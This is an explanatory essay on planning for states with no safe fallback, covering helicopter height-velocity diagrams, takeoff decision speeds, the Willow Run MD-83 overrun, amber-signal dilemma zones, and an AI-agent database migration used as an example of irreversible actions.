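# Avoid regions and points of no return: planning for moments when no fallback exists

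## What a fallback is, and how one can be missing

Some operations pass through states in which one failure leaves no safe way out. People in many trades plan for such moments, but most of the worked examples come from aviation, because regulators such as the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have written much of the practice into law. Pilots learn which combinations of height and speed to avoid, and the speed at which they are committed to a takeoff. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, raise a similar problem when a step destroys something nobody can restore.

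The basic term is the *fallback*: an action that, from the present state, still leads to an acceptable outcome after a named failure.

If a single-engine helicopter's engine stops while it is hovering at 100 feet, the pilot's only remedy is autorotation, an unpowered descent in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The FAA's *Helicopter Emergencies and Hazards* explains that the pilot then has only the energy stored in the turning blades to soften the landing. The manoeuvre will probably fail, because the helicopter is too low to pick up the airspeed it needs.

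Suppose an airliner is accelerating along a runway with no length to spare. Until it reaches V1, the takeoff decision speed, the crew can respond to an engine failure by braking. Past V1, braking would run the aircraft off the end of the runway, but it is moving fast enough to continue the takeoff and climb on its remaining engines, so the crew does that instead.

Neither the airliner's crew nor the helicopter pilot can stop safely, but the crew now has a different fallback, while the pilot has none.

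### Gap, handover and overlap

A *covered state* has at least one fallback for the failures considered. An *avoid region* is a set of states that have no fallback for a named failure and that operators are instructed to stay out of or cross quickly. For engine failure, the hover at 100 feet is in an avoid region, while every state in the airliner's takeoff run is covered.

A *point of no return* is the last state from which a given fallback still works. Often a different fallback exists beyond it, although the everyday phrase suggests that all is lost. For example, in the American rules for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.77 Landing Decision Point (LDP)* defines the landing decision point as the last point on the approach from which the pilot can still break off and climb away (a balked landing). Beyond it, the helicopter can still land. For Category A, the most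 demanding class of these aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.79* requires that if the critical engine (the one whose loss most reduces performance) fails anywhere on the approach, the helicopter must be able either to land and stop safely or to climb out.

Call the earlier fallback A and the later one B. What matters is when A stops working and when B starts.

```
                   time ------------------------------->

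A ends before      A  ===========
B begins           B                    ==============     gap

A ends just as     A  ================
B begins           B                  ================     handover

A ends after       A  =====================
B begins           B             =====================     overlap
```

A *gap* is a period when the old fallback, A, no longer works and the next one, B, does not work yet. If *a* is the last moment at which A works and *b* the first at which B works, the gap lasts *b* − *a*. An *overlap* is a period when both work, and it lasts *a* − *b*.

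Much of aviation law is designed to achieve the middle case, the handover. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols* defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop within the calculated stopping distance. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed at which, after the critical engine has failed, the pilot can continue and reach the required height. A therefore ends and B begins at the same speed. For helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.55* similarly describes the takeoff decision point as the first point from which a continued takeoff is assured and the last from which a rejected takeoff is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.367 Large transport category airplanes*, a large piston-engined transport aeroplane may take off only if it can stop safely at any time until V1 and can continue and climb if the critical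 engine fails at any time after V1.

If a handover has no overlap and the crew takes a second longer than planned to notice the failure, A has ended by the time anyone acts. The helicopter rule therefore includes the pilot's recognition time when setting the decision point. A runway longer than the minimum gives some overlap, and people must then choose where in the overlap to change from one plan to the other.

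That choice is the *commit point*, the point chosen and written down in advance after which the crew or operator continues the operation rather than abandoning it. It is easy to confuse with the point of no return, which depends on the state of the aircraft, the runway and the weather, whether or not anyone knows where it lies. If the fallbacks overlap, the commit point can be anywhere in the overlap. If there is a gap, it has to come no later than the end of A, and choosing it means accepting that there will be no fallback during the gap.

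Two terms in the definition of a fallback need to be precise. "Acceptable" needs a stated standard, such as no serious injury or no damage at all, because the same action can meet one and fail the other. "Leads to" has to hold for the people who will be at the controls. For smaller helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required that pilots be able to make the landing, including the power-off landing of a single-engine type, without exceptional skill or exceptionally favourable conditions.

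### Which failure the fallback is for

A state can have a fallback for some failures but not for others, and V1 shows how narrow the range of covered failures can be. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.107 Takeoff speeds* (2012) ties V1 to the speed at which the critical engine is assumed to fail. A crew past V1 is assured only that they can still fly if that engine fails.

On 8 March 2017 a Boeing MD-83 with 116 people on board had a different kind of failure while taking off from Willow Run Airport in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the case in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019). The aircraft had stood for two days beside a large hangar in high wind, and turbulence from the building had jammed its right elevator, one of the two hinged tail surfaces that raise the nose. The crew's checks could not reveal the jam, because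 the control column on this type moves only small tabs on the elevators, and the airflow then moves the elevators themselves. The column therefore felt normal during taxi. V1 was 139 knots, and the captain had briefed the usual plan of continuing the takeoff after an engine fire or failure at or above that speed. When he pulled back on the column, the nose did not rise, and he rejected the takeoff 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed some 950 feet of grass, and hit a fence and a raised road. One passenger had a minor injury.

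Fallback A (braking to a stop on the runway) ended near V1 as usual, but fallback B (flying away) never began. For the loss of an engine, the aircraft had a fallback throughout the takeoff roll. For the jammed elevator, it had none after V1. Choosing a different V1 would not have helped, because an aircraft that cannot raise its nose cannot take off at any speed. Only discovering the jam earlier, while A still worked, would have helped, but the NTSB found that the lack of response did not become apparent to the captain in time for him to stop on the runway.

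*Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, treats this as the standing exception to the rule of continuing after V1: if the aircraft cannot get airborne and there is no effective remedy, the crew has to reject and expect to overrun. The NTSB called the captain's decision timely and appropriate. Under the definition used here, though, his action was the least bad one available, which falls short of a fallback. Whether it came close depends on which outcomes count as acceptable. It failed any standard that rules out a wrecked aircraft but, with some luck, met a standard of no serious injury.

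The wind-jammed elevator was a conceivable failure. A later NTSB report on another aircraft of the same DC-9/MD-80 family cites an earlier instance, a rejected takeoff in Germany in 1999. But V1 is not meant to cover this kind of failure.

A helicopter's published avoid region also depends on the kind of power loss it covers. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations based the limiting height-speed envelope for a single-engine helicopter on the loss of all power, which leaves only autorotation. For a twin whose engines are properly isolated from each other, it used the loss of one engine with the other still running. The flight manual of the AW139, a medium twin, also starts from the failure of one engine, according to the definition reproduced in the magazine Vertical. So a twin hovering at 100 feet may be outside its published avoid region and still have no safe way to land if both engines stop,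 for instance because of contaminated fuel.

This can be put more exactly. Let C(*f*) be the set of states that have a fallback for failure *f*. The states covered for a list of failures *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ are those that lie in every one of the sets:

C(*f*₁) ∩ C(*f*₂) ∩ … ∩ C(*f*ₙ)

Adding a failure to the list can shrink the covered set but never enlarge it, so a large covered set may only mean that the list is short. Two simultaneous failures need their own entry, because a state in both C(*f*₁) and C(*f*₂) may have no fallback if *f*₁ and *f*₂ happen together.

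The formula also counts some states as having a fallback when the crew may be unable to choose it in time. Suppose braking is the right response to one failure and flying on is the right response to another. A state can belong to both sets and still leave the crew stuck if they cannot tell in time which failure they have. A fallback therefore helps only if the crew has enough information to know when to use it. At Willow Run, the other pilot's first reaction to the rejected takeoff was "don't abort above V1 like that", which is correct for an engine failure, and the captain answered, "it wasn't flying."

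### Three reasons why a gap exists

Some gaps are physical, meaning that energy or time runs out before the next fallback can start. The hovering helicopter is a clear example. *Vertical* compares it to a parachutist who jumps from too low a height for the canopy to open in time. Such gaps usually end as the operation continues, for example when the helicopter has gained speed or descended to a few feet. The important measure is *exposure time*, the time spent in a gap or an avoid region.

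Other gaps come from *irreversible actions*, which are actions whose effects the actor cannot undo or adequately make good. Suppose an AI agent moves a company's records from an old database to a new one. While the old copy exists, the fallback for a faulty transfer is to go back to it. Once somebody has checked that the new copy is reliable, it can serve as the starting point for any repair. The fallbacks overlap if the agent deletes the old copy after that check, but deleting it earlier opens a gap. Deleting it faster does not make the records recoverable, and if the transfer was faulty, waiting does not close the gap either. The agent can avoid the gap by checking the new copy before deleting the old one, or by keeping a second copy of the records.

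Some gaps remain because nobody has accepted the expense, weight or inconvenience of closing them. Willow Run had closed one by adding a 1,000-foot safety area beyond the runway between 2006 and 2009, during a national programme that the FAA began in 1999. According to the NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), the area likely contributed to the absence of serious injuries. Another gap was still open in the same accident. The MD-83's elevators had, by design, no locks to hold them still in gusts, and the crew had no way to find out before takeoff that one had jammed. The investigators listed the lack of such a check among the safety issues. The crew would have found the jam with one while the aircraft was still standing.

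A gap can have more than one cause, so the label people put on it deserves some suspicion. The gap in the hover at 100 feet looks like pure physics, but the physics assumes one engine, and a buyer can choose a helicopter with more. According to the FAA handbook's chapter on performance, manufacturers leave the fast, low shaded area out of the diagrams for multiengine helicopters that can safely hover and fly on a single engine. A second engine adds cost and weight, and for much of the work that small helicopters do, the owner may reasonably decline it. But the gap then exists by decision, and somebody should be able to say who made that decision and why, rather than blame physics for a gap that was merely expensive to close.

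### The order of work

The practice has five steps. The first is to find the uncovered states for each named failure and calculate the last moment at which each fallback works. The second is to use those results to place the commit point. The third is for the people in charge to decide in time, because even a correctly placed commit point is of little use to a crew that recognises the failure late or argues about it. The fourth is to shorten the exposure by putting the operation's steps in a better order or passing more quickly through whatever gap remains. Some exposure is usually left, and the fifth step is to accept it or refuse the operation.

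Without a limit, accepting gaps becomes a habit. A *risk budget* sets a maximum for the total probability of harm from all the exposures in one operation. Refusing to accept a gap must also be a real option, because a procedure that accepts every remaining gap is only a formality.

In practice, the analysis doesn't run straight through in this order. Moving a step to shorten a gap also moves the points of no return, so the commit point has to be placed again. A design change can mean starting the whole analysis over. The order of the analysis still matters, because a crew cannot sensibly accept an exposure that nobody has located, and it makes no sense to hurry through a gap that reordering the steps would have removed.

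Two more terms apply when a machine does part of this work. A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the main one would leave the covered states. It enforces a fallback without waiting for a person to notice and decide, though like any fallback it covers only the failures its designers anticipated. A *plan segment* is a part of a plan that somebody approves and an agent then carries out as one unit before the next check. It corresponds to the stretch of runway beyond V1, because whoever approves the segment approves every state inside it, including any from which there is no way back.

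## Mapping the states without a fallback: the helicopter height-velocity diagram

Helicopter manufacturers must find the states without a fallback before regulators will certify a new type. They publish these states in the flight manual as a *height-velocity diagram*, which plots airspeed against height above the ground and shades the combinations from which an average pilot may be unable to land without damage after an engine failure. Pilots often call it the dead man's curve. Its odd shape follows from how a helicopter lands without power.

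### Autorotation, stage by stage

A helicopter in flight holds energy in its height, its forward speed and the spin of its rotor. In autorotation the pilot moves energy between these stores so that the rotor has enough left at landing.

When the engine stops, a freewheeling unit disconnects it from the rotor, which keeps turning but slows quickly because of drag on the blades. The pilot therefore lowers the collective, the lever that changes the angle of all the blades together. Flatter blades produce less drag and less lift, so the helicopter sinks, and air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The pilot uses the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor disk, to settle at a good gliding speed.

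In the steady descent that follows, airspeed and rotor speed stay constant and only height decreases. According to the FAA's *Helicopter Performance*, the S-300, a light helicopter, sinks at 1,600 feet per minute at 54 mph, with the rotor at a constant 471 rpm. At 35 mph (30 knots), it sinks at more than 2,200 feet per minute and has much less forward speed to use at the end of the descent.

The next stage, the flare, depends on forward speed. Near the ground the pilot pulls the cyclic back, which tilts the rotor rearward. This slows both the forward motion and the descent, and drives more air through the disk, so the rotor speeds up. The pilot then levels the helicopter between 3 and 15 feet and raises the collective, which increases the pitch of the blades. The extra lift cushions the touchdown but uses up the rotor's spin, so the pilot can do this only once. If the pilot raises the collective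 too early, the rotor slows before the helicopter reaches the ground, and the helicopter drops the rest of the way. According to the FAA, a practice autorotation takes 23 seconds, with the quick, precise movements in the last five.

### A hover at 100 feet, in numbers

All the energy can conveniently be measured in feet of height. A speed *v* is worth *v*²/2*g* feet, the height an object would have to fall, without drag, to reach that speed. When the S-300 glides at 54 mph, its forward speed is worth 97 feet and its downward speed 11 feet. It also uses nearly 27 feet of height every second to keep the rotor turning.

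Suppose the engine of the same helicopter stops while it is hovering at 100 feet. To reach the speed of the steady glide, the pilot must trade away 108 feet of height, which is already more than the helicopter has. The rotor also uses energy during the dive. The FAA's *AC 27-1A* (1997), an advisory circular for people who test small helicopters, gives 10 to 20 degrees nose-down as the steepest dive allowed in past tests. At 20 degrees the helicopter gains roughly 12 feet per second of forward speed each second, so it needs almost seven seconds to reach 54 mph, and in that time the rotor uses energy equal to some 180 feet of height. If the pilot takes one second to react, that adds about 27 feet, because the rotor loses energy holding the helicopter up during that second and must regain it afterwards. In total, the pilot needs about 315 feet.

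This estimate is rough because a good pilot can flare from less than full gliding speed, which lowers it, while the higher sink rate at low airspeed raises it. But even half of 315 feet is more height than the pilot has.

The alternative is to come straight down and rely on the energy already in the rotor. *An Analysis of the Helicopter Height Velocity Diagram* (Hanley and DeVore, 1968) lists figures for three helicopters that the FAA tested. The lightest weighed 1,670 pounds. Its rotor's energy at normal speed, calculated from the rotor's inertia, disk area and tip speed, was about 179,000 foot-pounds. Its engine, at its continuous rating of 160 horsepower, delivered 88,000 foot-pounds per second, so the rotor could have replaced the engine for about two seconds at most. In practice the time is shorter, because a rotor that turns too slowly cannot hold the helicopter up. A rotor that has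 lost a quarter of its speed has given up less than half its energy, but at the same blade angle it produces only 56 percent of its former lift.

An object falling freely from 100 feet takes 2.5 seconds and lands at 55 mph. From three feet, it takes 0.4 seconds and lands at under 10 mph. A helicopter that loses power falls more slowly because its rotor still provides lift, and from three feet it lands with the rotor still turning at most of its normal speed. The rotor can therefore provide enough lift for a safe landing from a low hover, but not from a hover at 100 feet.

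### The two avoid regions

In outline, and not to scale, the diagram for a single-engine helicopter looks like this, with the avoid regions marked #:

```
 height
   ^
   |
 H |\
   |###\
   |######\
   |#########\
   |##########| K
   |########/
   |####/
 L |/          takeoff corridor        ________
   |                             _____/########
   +-------------------------------------------> airspeed
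```

Below L, the low hover height, the pilot lands on rotor energy alone. The FAA has pilots practise this from two or three feet. They hold the collective still, let the helicopter settle, and raise the collective when the helicopter is about a foot above the surface. According to the FAA, at that height and a walking pace, even a pilot who failed to notice the power loss would probably survive the landing. Above H, the high hover height, the pilot has room to dive, gain speed and glide. Between L and H, the helicopter is too high to land on rotor energy alone and too low to gain enough speed in a dive. This region narrows as airspeed rises, because a helicopter that is already moving has less speed to gain, and it ends at K, the knee.

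The region at the lower right has a different cause. At 100 knots, a helicopter's forward speed gives it energy equivalent to about 440 feet of height, far more than the landing needs. But at a height of ten feet, the pilot has perhaps a second to notice the failure and flare, and a hard flare swings the long tail boom down toward the ground. The helicopter hits the ground at high speed before the pilot can use that energy. A little more height gives much more time, so this region covers only a small range of heights.

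A normal takeoff passes between the two avoid regions. The pilot starts moving forward at two or three feet above the ground and climbs only as the airspeed approaches a safe speed for autorotation. AC 27-1A calls for a corridor with at least five knots of clearance from the critical parts of the diagram.

### The FAA tests of the 1960s

Thin air and heavy loads both enlarge the low-speed region. In the early 1960s the FAA wanted a practical way to calculate the increase, so it tested three single-engine helicopters with very different rotors, each in a separate project. Hanley and DeVore then analysed the three sets of results together. They left out the high-speed region, which they considered less important. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

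| | No. 1 | No. 2 | No. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight (lb) | 2,850 | 1,670 | 13,000 |
| Weight per square foot of rotor disk (lb) | 2.63 | 3.32 | 5.28 |
| Rotor inertia (slug ft²) | 710 | 140 | 5,800 |
| Rotor energy, in feet of height | 172 | 107 | 140 |
| Seconds for which it could replace the engine | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Experienced test pilots flew each helicopter at several weights and from airfields at several elevations. They cut the throttle in steady level flight or a hover and tried to make the best possible landing every time, touching down at whatever forward speed they chose. They flew the upper-boundary tests twice, once lowering the collective immediately and once after a one-second delay, but always reacted immediately in the lower-boundary tests. Hanley and DeVore admitted that cutting the power in an accelerating climb would have been more realistic for takeoffs,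 but it introduced too many variables and was more dangerous and expensive.

The diagrams had nearly the same shape for all three helicopters. The knee lay at about 100 feet in every case, and the low hover height was about 10 feet at sea level and maximum weight. The speed at the knee, *V*, rose in a straight line with weight and with altitude. For a change in weight Δ*W* and a rotor disk of area *A*,

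Δ*V* = 22.6 × Δ*W*/*A*

with speed in miles per hour, weight in pounds and area in square feet. The constant came out between 22.5 and 22.8 for each of the three. No such common formula emerged for altitude, where *V* rose by 1.6 to 2.5 mph per thousand feet, and Hanley and DeVore recommended using the highest value. The high hover height in feet followed from *V* alone:

*H* = 200 + 0.1336 *V*²

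A helicopter with its knee at 40 mph at sea level would therefore have a high hover height of 414 feet. At 5,000 feet, allowing 2.5 mph per thousand feet, the knee speed rises to 52.5 mph and the high hover height to 568 feet. A pilot who remembers the sea-level figure and hovers 450 feet above a mountain site at that altitude is inside the avoid region.

Rotor inertia mattered less than one might expect. The helicopter with the most inertia per pound did not have the lowest knee speed, and its rotor slowed fastest after the throttle cut. Hanley and DeVore attribute the loss of rotor speed to disk loading, the weight each square foot of rotor carries. A big rotor also turns slowly, so it stores less energy than its inertia suggests, as the table shows for No. 3. Adding inertia can still help. Kumar (2021), in *Understanding ‘The Dead Man’s Curve’*, notes that a manufacturer may add weights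 to the blade tips when a rotor slows too quickly to give the pilot the required reaction time.

Hanley and DeVore concluded that a manufacturer could test one point, the knee, and calculate the whole family of diagrams from it for any conventional single-rotor helicopter up to 8,000 feet. Three aircraft is a small sample for so broad a conclusion, though they spanned a wide range. The FAA's later guidance, AC 27-1A, was much more cautious. It calls the diagram the least predictable of all the performance items, forbids testers to extrapolate to higher weights, and limits extrapolation in altitude to 2,000 feet, using an FAA-approved method.

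### What the rules require

Two rules in the Code of Federal Regulations are titled *Height-velocity envelope*. Section 27.87 (2024) covers smaller, "normal category" helicopters, and § 29.87 covers large transport helicopters. Each requires a diagram only if a safe landing is impossible from some states after the failure that rule specifies.

| Rule | Helicopter | Failure assumed | Altitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
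| § 27.87 | One engine | All power lost, full autorotation | Sea level to 7,000 ft density altitude, or the helicopter's ceiling if lower |
| § 27.87 | Several engines, isolated from each other | One engine lost, the rest at their minimum specified power | The same |
| § 29.87 | Several engines, isolated to Category A standard | Critical engine lost | Every altitude and temperature approved for takeoff and landing |
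| § 29.87 | One engine, or several without that isolation | All power lost | The same |

Density altitude is the altitude at which standard air would be as thin as the air is that day, so a hot airfield has a higher density altitude than its elevation. Under both rules, the manufacturer may reduce the weight as altitude increases, but not below the helicopter's approved maximum or the most it can lift in a hover away from the cushioning effect of the ground, whichever is lower.

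AC 27-1A describes a cautious routine for the tests. Testers usually begin at light weight and change one thing at a time. They approach the high hover point from above, the low hover point from below and the knee from the fast side. The wind must be no more than two knots, and crews add ballast or fuel often enough to keep the weight between 1 percent under and 5 percent over the target. A landing does not count as a success if it bends the structure or landing gear beyond maintenance limits or demands exceptional skill.

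The testers must also allow time for a startled pilot to react. Above the knee, where the helicopter is cruising or hovering high, they wait at least one second after cutting the power before moving a control. Below the knee they allow only a normal reaction time, presumably because a pilot who is taking off already has both hands on the controls and is paying full attention. In a low hover they are not allowed to lower the collective first, even though this could make the result look better, because a surprised pilot would not do it.

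Other testers assume a two-second delay. Shawn Coyle wrote on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2012) that military testing uses two seconds for all the controls, while civil testing uses one second for the collective alone. The textbook *Helicopter Test and Evaluation*, quoted by another PPRuNe contributor, also uses a total delay of two seconds. For the S-300 in the example above, the extra second would use up about another 27 feet. Two correct diagrams for the same helicopter can therefore differ, so a pilot needs to know which delay the manual's diagram assumes.

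### What the line does not promise

Engelsman (1990), in *Enter At Own Risk*, warns that the diagram has no margin for error, unlike the other performance data in a flight manual. Manufacturers want the smallest possible avoid region, and they hire some of the best pilots on the type to find its edge. He adds that instructors seeking a more demanding exercise close to the line have had accidents on the side marked safe.

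The FAA describes the diagram more gently, as showing where an average pilot can land successfully. The ban on exceptional skill in the tests supports that description, and Hanley and DeVore wanted manufacturers to add a margin for the average pilot. But AC 27-1A tells reviewers to find out how much conservatism a diagram contains, "if any", and notes that the ordinary pilot will fly near the line without the gradual build-up the test pilots had. Engelsman's warning is safer to act on, because a test pilot knows that the throttle is about to close, and the delay is the only part of the method that represents surprise. The FAA reports that accident investigators have found pilots reacting too slowly to real power failures even at cruising speed, where they have the most time.

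Several other assumptions are easy to forget once the line is on paper:

- The helicopter is in level flight or a steady hover when the power fails. AC 27-1A warns that any climb or sink at that moment can decide whether the landing works, so a helicopter descending slowly through 500 feet is worse off than one hovering there.
- The ground below is suitable for a landing. The definition for the AW139 specifies a smooth, level and hard surface, and someone hovering over trees does not have one.
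- The air is calm. A pilot hovering in a 45-knot wind reads 45 knots on the airspeed indicator and may appear to be safely past the knee. But the helicopter is not moving over the ground, so, as Engelsman points out, the pilot cannot flare without landing backwards.
- The weight and altitude fall within those of the diagram. For the Robinson R44 II, the FAA's sample diagram is valid at 8,500 feet density altitude only up to about 2,500 pounds. At higher weights the values are unknown.

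The diagram also applies only to the failure the manufacturer tested. Kumar asked whether it could guide a pilot who had lost the tail rotor, the small rotor that stops the fuselage from spinning, since autorotation can be the remedy there too. Adam Lowes, a flight test instructor, told him it might not apply. The tests allow the helicopter to touch down with forward speed, which is possible only because the pilot can still steer.

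The line is also a poor guide to how bad an accident inside it would be. The textbook quoted on PPRuNe describes the region as one where a total loss of power is unlikely to be survivable. Certification uses a stricter standard, which counts bent landing gear as a failure. Most types of helicopter are inside the avoid region when moving slightly more than five feet above the ground, where an engine failure will damage the skids but probably not much else, according to Engelsman. An engine failure at 100 feet is likely to be far worse. In the terms used earlier, the "acceptable" outcome for this line is an undamaged aircraft. A line based on whether everybody survives would enclose a smaller region, but flight manuals do not usually print one.

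### A limit or a piece of advice?

The diagram is advisory for most small helicopters. § 27.87 is one of the performance requirements, and the FAA says pilots may fly manoeuvres in the shaded area, though they should weigh the risk against the value of the work. Engelsman agrees and thinks some manuals are wrong to print the diagram among their limitations.

He overgeneralizes about large helicopters. *Limiting height-velocity envelope* (2024), § 29.1517 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets an operating limitation for Category A rotorcraft. The manufacturer must establish the range of heights from which a safe landing is impossible after a power failure, how that range varies with speed, and other relevant information such as the kind of landing surface. Kumar adds that a Category A helicopter has no height-velocity restriction while its crew keeps to the published Category A takeoff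 and landing profiles. The two statements are compatible because the crew can still land or fly away if an engine fails on those profiles.

So the same shaded area can be a prohibition for one helicopter and a caution for another. Small single-engine helicopters get only the caution, although flying there is no safer for them. The difference seems to reflect what people use small helicopters for, since much of that work would stop if the region were forbidden.

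### Work that takes place inside the region

Crews who maintain power lines hover beside the wires, often for long periods. Others hover to fix marker balls to the lines or to hook up loads that hang below the helicopter. With a 100-foot line, a pilot picking up a load from the ground has to hover at a little over 100 feet, almost exactly the height where the FAA tests found the avoid region to be widest. A photographer may want a hover at 200 feet. Engelsman advises asking whether the picture really needs it, or whether the pilot could go higher or keep some airspeed.

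Military crews do the same with dipping sonar, a listening device lowered into the sea on a cable. Kumar reports that the Indian Navy's Sea King Mk. 42B hovers at 50 feet to use it and the Russian Ka-28 at about 75, heights that are a compromise between the sonar's requirements and the risk. Both helicopters have two engines, so they keep some power if one fails.

Line work can expose a crew for hours in a day, but takeoff from a confined area exposes it only briefly. A pilot leaving a clearing surrounded by trees has no room to accelerate at three feet and must climb almost straight up. At 500 feet per minute, going from 10 feet to 100 takes about 11 seconds, and the helicopter then needs several more seconds to accelerate past the knee. Until then, there is no fallback for an engine failure, but the pilot knows roughly how long the exposure will last and can decide before lifting off whether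 the trip is worth it. Some regulators approve such exposure for commercial operators under certain conditions.

Inside the region, a pilot can still reduce the harm. Engelsman recommends a seat in good enough condition to absorb an impact, a tight harness and a helmet. These make the people inside more likely to survive, but they don't restore a fallback in the strict sense, since the helicopter will still crash.

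### Electric aircraft

Electric vertical-takeoff aircraft also fly low and slow during takeoff and landing, but the helicopter diagram does not apply to them directly. Many use several small rotors, which store little energy and generally cannot autorotate. The failures to plan for also differ, such as the loss of one motor or of a battery that powers several motors. Many of these aircraft have wings, however, and can glide once they are fast enough.

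*Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) is relevant to that last phase. It calculates the states from which a fixed-wing aircraft that has lost propulsion at a height of 36 metres or less can still reach an acceptable touchdown. The limits set by stalling and structural strength are absolute. Inside them is a smaller region of normal operation, which the aircraft may leave temporarily if it needs more room to manoeuvre for a safe landing. The calculation adds up a penalty for doing so.

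The grading would also be useful in a helicopter manual, where a state is either shaded or not and five feet looks the same as 100. The calculation treats the aircraft as a single moving weight (a point-mass model), so test pilots would still have to check such an envelope in flight, much as they check the helicopter's.

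## Calculating the last moment at which a fallback still works

Test pilots find the edge of a helicopter's avoid region by flying close to it. If the motion is simpler, an engineer can calculate the edge. For a car approaching a traffic light, this takes only school physics. When the light turns amber (yellow in the US), the driver has two fallbacks, stopping before the line or getting across before the light turns red. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) asked whether a driver who keeps to the speed limit could be unable to do either.

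### The amber light

Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* when the light changes. The driver takes *t* seconds to react, and in that time the car covers *v·t*. It then brakes, losing *b* of speed every second, so it stops after another *v*/*b* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, which makes the braking distance *v*²/(2*b*). The stopping distance is therefore

*x*_stop = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*b*)

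If the car is nearer to the line than this, it cannot stop in time.

To clear the intersection, the whole car has to pass the far side before the amber ends. If the amber lasts *T* seconds, a car at steady speed covers *v·T*, and it needs *w* + *L* of that for the width of the intersection and its own length. The farthest point from which it can still clear is

*x*_clear = *v·T* − (*w* + *L*)

When *x*_clear is smaller than *x*_stop, a car between the two can neither stop nor clear. That strip of road is a gap in this report's terms, and Gazis, Herman and Maradudin called it the dilemma zone.

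A car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), whose driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 m/s², has a stopping distance of 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 metres. If the amber lasts 3 seconds and *w* + *L* is 20 metres, the clearing distance is 45 − 20 = 25 metres. A driver who is 40 metres away when the light changes cannot stop at that braking rate, and if they drive on, they will be only 5 metres past the line when the light turns red.

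The gap closes when the two distances are equal, which gives the shortest adequate amber:

*T*_min = *t* + *v*/(2*b*) + (*w* + *L*)/*v* = 1 + 2.5 + 1.33 = 4.83 seconds

The 3-second amber is 1.83 seconds too short, which is also how long a car takes to drive through the strip. If a car passes every six seconds, there will be a car in the strip at about three in ten changes of the light.

Drivers can do very little about this. Going slower doesn't help enough, because *T*_min is at least 4.65 seconds at any steady speed, with the minimum at about 11 m/s. A driver who speeds up at 2 m/s² after reacting gains 4 metres and breaks the speed limit. Whoever sets the timer has to fix the problem, because that person controls *T* and the driver usually doesn't know it.

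Gazis and colleagues also timed traffic lights in the Detroit area. At 13 of the 15 approaches for which they calculated a minimum amber time, the actual amber was shorter than even their most lenient minimum, which assumed that the driver reacted in 0.75 seconds and then braked very hard. They had also heard of a California driver who got a ticket at an intersection where the amber lasted about 1.5 seconds.

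### Whose stopping distance?

The answer of 4.83 seconds depends on the car, the driver and the road. Changing one assumption at a time gives the results below. The first two distances are for a 3-second amber.

| Assumption changed | Cannot stop if nearer than | Cannot clear if farther than | Amber that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 m | 25 m | 4.83 s |
| Driver takes 2 s to react | 67.5 m | 25 m | 5.83 s |
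| Slippery road, *b* = 2 m/s² | 71.3 m | 25 m | 6.08 s |
| Long truck, *w* + *L* = 35 m | 52.5 m | 10 m | 5.83 s |
| Speed of 18 m/s | 72 m | 34 m | 5.11 s |

The truck row uses a car's braking rate, which is generous to the truck. Gazis and colleagues pointed out that the law allows unusual vehicles on the road, which is a reason to account for them when timing signals.

In *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011) filmed more than 80 approaches in five American states and analysed about 7,500 vehicles. They confirmed the values for an ordinary driver, a reaction time of 1.0 second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared, or about 3 m/s². But the 85th-percentile driver went about 7 mph over the limit, so they recommended using measured speeds. In the example, that driver would be going roughly 18 m/s. Even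 with the corrected amber of 4.83 seconds, a driver at that speed who is between 67 and 72 metres from the line when the amber starts can neither stop at the line nor clear the intersection before red.

They also described how practice has split the formula. The first two terms now usually set the amber, and the third sets a short period in which every approach has a red light. In the example, that means 3.5 seconds of amber and 1.33 seconds of all-red. Being in the intersection on red can then be an acceptable outcome, because it is harmless while nobody else has a green. According to Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*, drivers under a "permissive" yellow law may enter until the last moment of yellow, while under a "restrictive" law they may enter only if they can clear the intersection before red. Whether a car at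 a given distance can lawfully go through therefore depends partly on the local law.

An amber long enough for every driver to either stop or clear the intersection leaves many drivers able to do either. McGee and colleagues call this overlap the Type II dilemma zone, the stretch where between 10 and 90 percent of drivers stop, typically 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the line. It exists at every amber, however well timed. If the first driver brakes and the one behind has decided to go, they can collide even though each choice would have been safe on its own. A takeoff involves the same pair of distances, but the crew agrees on the choice beforehand.

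Observations at five intersections, reported in *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, did not support the worry that drivers would treat a longer yellow as more green. Cesme and colleagues found that a longer yellow is associated with fewer red-light violations, though the evidence on crashes is limited and inconsistent. They also note that the 1960 model was meant to give insight into the problem and was worked out for cars going straight ahead. Most American agencies now use some version of it anyway.

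### Four names for one boundary

The amber calculation has a general form. The *state* of a system is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, here the car's distance and speed. The *control*, written *u*, is what the operator does from now on, and *x*(τ) is the resulting state after time τ. Research fields use different names for the boundary between states with a fallback and states without one.

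The *viability kernel* of a set *K* of acceptable states contains every state from which the system can stay acceptable for ever:

Viab(*K*) = { *x* : some *u* keeps *x*(τ) in *K* for all τ ≥ 0 }

If "acceptable" means "not in a collision", these are the covered states. Robotics researchers more often describe the other side of the boundary. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, defined such a state as one from which a collision eventually happens whatever the robot does. With *F* for the set of collision states,

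ICS = { *x* : every *u* leads to *x*(τ) in *F* for some τ ≥ 0 }

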